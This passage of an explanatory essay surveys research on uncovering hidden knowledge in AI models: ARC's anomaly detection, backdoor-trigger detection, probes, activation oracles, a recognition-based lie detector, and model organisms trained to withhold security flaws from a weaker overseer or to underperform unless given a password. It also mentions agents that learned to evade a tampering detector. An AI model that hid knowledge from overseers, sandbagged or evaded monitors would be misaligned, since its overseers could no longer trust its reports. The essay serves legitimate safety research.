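An unfamiliar reason isn't always a bad one, though. Suppose the vault moves the diamond to a safer room during a robbery and brings it back afterward. The method might flag that plan too, so someone would have to decide which new reasons are acceptable.

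The method also depends on several things that nobody knows how to do. In 2022 ARC was still working out how to define an explanation precisely, how to use one to judge a new case, and how to find one in a large network. *Backdoor* detection is a simpler problem to practice on. An attacker trains a network to behave normally except when its input contains a secret trigger. The defender then has to recognize inputs with the trigger from how the network processes them. The attacker knows the trigger, so the defender's answers are easy to score.

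### ARC's progress up to 2026

ARC's 2025 goal of understanding a network's outputs better than by running it on random examples led to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), which estimates the average output of simple layered networks over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. ARC's method instead calculates an estimate from the network's weights, the adjustable numbers set during training, without running the network.

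For a network with *n* units in each layer, ARC's method takes about 1/*n* as long as sampling to reach the same accuracy, once *n* is large enough. In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much arithmetic as sampling. It could also estimate the chance of some very rare outputs. With about as much computing as 10,000 random samples take, it could sometimes estimate a chance of one in a million to within 30%, even though such an event would almost certainly not occur in the samples. This would be useful for a system that behaves badly only rarely.

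But the networks in these tests were untrained, with random weights, so they had learned nothing. ARC hasn't yet extended the method to trained networks, and even tiny ones are hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions.

Mechanistic anomaly detection has made less progress. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher's account of the program, describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to this account, nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it.

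In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's returning executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The director is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks finding them is probably impractical. If the program fails, the director sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. For now, mechanistic anomaly detection is an idea about what a solution might look like, and an owner can't use it to check a vault.

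### Planted secrets

Other researchers test methods more directly by training a model to hide a particular fact and then checking whether a method can recover it. They know the right answer because they chose the fact.

The "quirky" models of 2023, an early example, made systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could score the probes. Probes in the middle layers often picked up the model's knowledge independently of its final output, according to the summary in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026).

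A probe can also be accurate without using information that only the model has. If a model usually gets questions about obscure rivers wrong, a probe can predict its mistakes from the topic alone. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes such public information from private information, such as whether the model recalled a fact. One way to separate them is to train a second probe to predict the first model's mistakes from a different model's activations on the same questions. If the second probe does equally well, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence of private information.

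A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. An *activation oracle* is more flexible because it is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language, such as "What word is this model hiding?"

*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, describes how to train an activation oracle from a copy of the model it will examine, using about a million examples. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard tasks include answering yes-or-no questions and predicting the words that came before or after a set of activations. The second task needs no human labels because the answers are in the original text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

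*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compares several methods on 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. Each method must guess the word using only a model's activations on ordinary prompts. A guess counts as correct if it matches the word or is closely related in meaning. An activation oracle scored highest, but a simpler method that needed no special training came close. The simpler method did noticeably better than the oracle on a second task, identifying whether a model had learned to assume its user was a man or a woman.

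An oracle's answer can mislead even when it is right. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. In the vault example, such an oracle might reconstruct the camera picture and judge the picture, as a human simulator does.

Oracles also give no sign of how sure they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too vague to check. An oracle can also be unable to describe a concept that is present in the activations, so a concept missing from its answers may still be there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies this problem.

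Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, avoids free-text answers by adapting a police method. An investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto gives the model a question with its possible answers and reads from the model's internal state which answer it recognizes as correct. The method does not require an honest version of the model for comparison or statements labeled true or false.

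Recognition scores stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 whether the model had been prompted to deceive, trained to underperform, or made to answer properly only after receiving a password. When researchers removed the knowledge from a model, its score fell to the level seen on questions it had never been able to answer. The method can therefore distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't, which its replies alone don't show. However, measuring recognition requires someone who knows the right answers, and the method can recognize an answer only if it is among the options.

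### Models that are harder to unlock

Extracting a secret planted in a test model is weak evidence that a method works if the secret was easy to extract. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that a few rounds of questions or a little unrelated training often revealed the secrets in earlier test models, so they built a model whose secret is harder to extract.

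The stronger model's task is to find security flaws in short programs, and a weaker model oversees it. The stronger model reports the kinds of flaw that the overseer usually finds but withholds the kinds that the overseer usually misses. Finke and colleagues know which flaws the programs contain because most of the programs come from public collections of known flaws. They can also read the model's written reasoning, which the overseer can't see and which often names the flaw that the model then withholds. Without that reasoning, they couldn't rule out that the model had lost the ability to find the flaw.

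The table gives the share of hard flaws that three of the models reported:

| Model | After up to ten rounds of questions | After brief training on unrelated chats |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed to hide the flaws | 31% | 53% |
| Trained to hide them unless it gets a password | 39% | 31% |
| Finke and colleagues' final model | 0% | 3% |

The final model could still be unlocked with eight times as much unrelated training, after which it reported 40% of the hard flaws. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that methods that read the model's internals might also succeed, but they didn't test any. Their results and Dingeto's therefore can't show how well internal methods work on a model built to resist elicitation.

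### When nobody has the answer

Even a method that uncovered the hidden knowledge in every test model might fail on knowledge that no evaluator has. People already have names for a hidden English word or a memory leak in a program, but the vault's system might rely on a fact about the physics of its cameras that nobody has ever described. An oracle that learned to answer from human text might then give the nearest familiar answer, such as "The camera is working."

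Planted secrets may also be stored in an unusual way, because a short period of extra training can leave a simple pattern that a probe finds easily. Knowledge that a model builds up over its whole training may be spread more widely through the network, and so may a gradually developed habit of hiding it.

Researchers also use the known answers to choose their methods. Roger and colleagues withheld the true labels during training but used them to choose which methods to present in the main part of their paper. They found that concept erasure did better than the other probes when fakes were common relative to real positives. In a real vault, the owner wouldn't know how common the fakes were and might pick the wrong method without ever finding out.

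A system may also change in response to the test. Roger and colleagues used fixed programs, and nothing in their experiment tried to evade detection. If developers train a system to avoid setting off a probe, it may stop tampering or learn to tamper in ways the probe misses. The block-moving agents described earlier learned to tamper undetected when they were trained against a tampering detector.

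A more demanding test would use facts that nobody knows yet but that somebody can check later. Researchers could read a model's prediction about an unproved conjecture from its internals, record it, and wait for a formal proof or disproof. If the reading turned out wrong, either the method misread the model or the model's prediction was wrong. Comparing the readings with the model's stated predictions over many conjectures could partly separate these two errors. If the readings were right more often than the statements, the method would have recovered information missing from the statements. This still wouldn't test the method on facts that can never be checked, such as whether a perfect replica has replaced the diamond.
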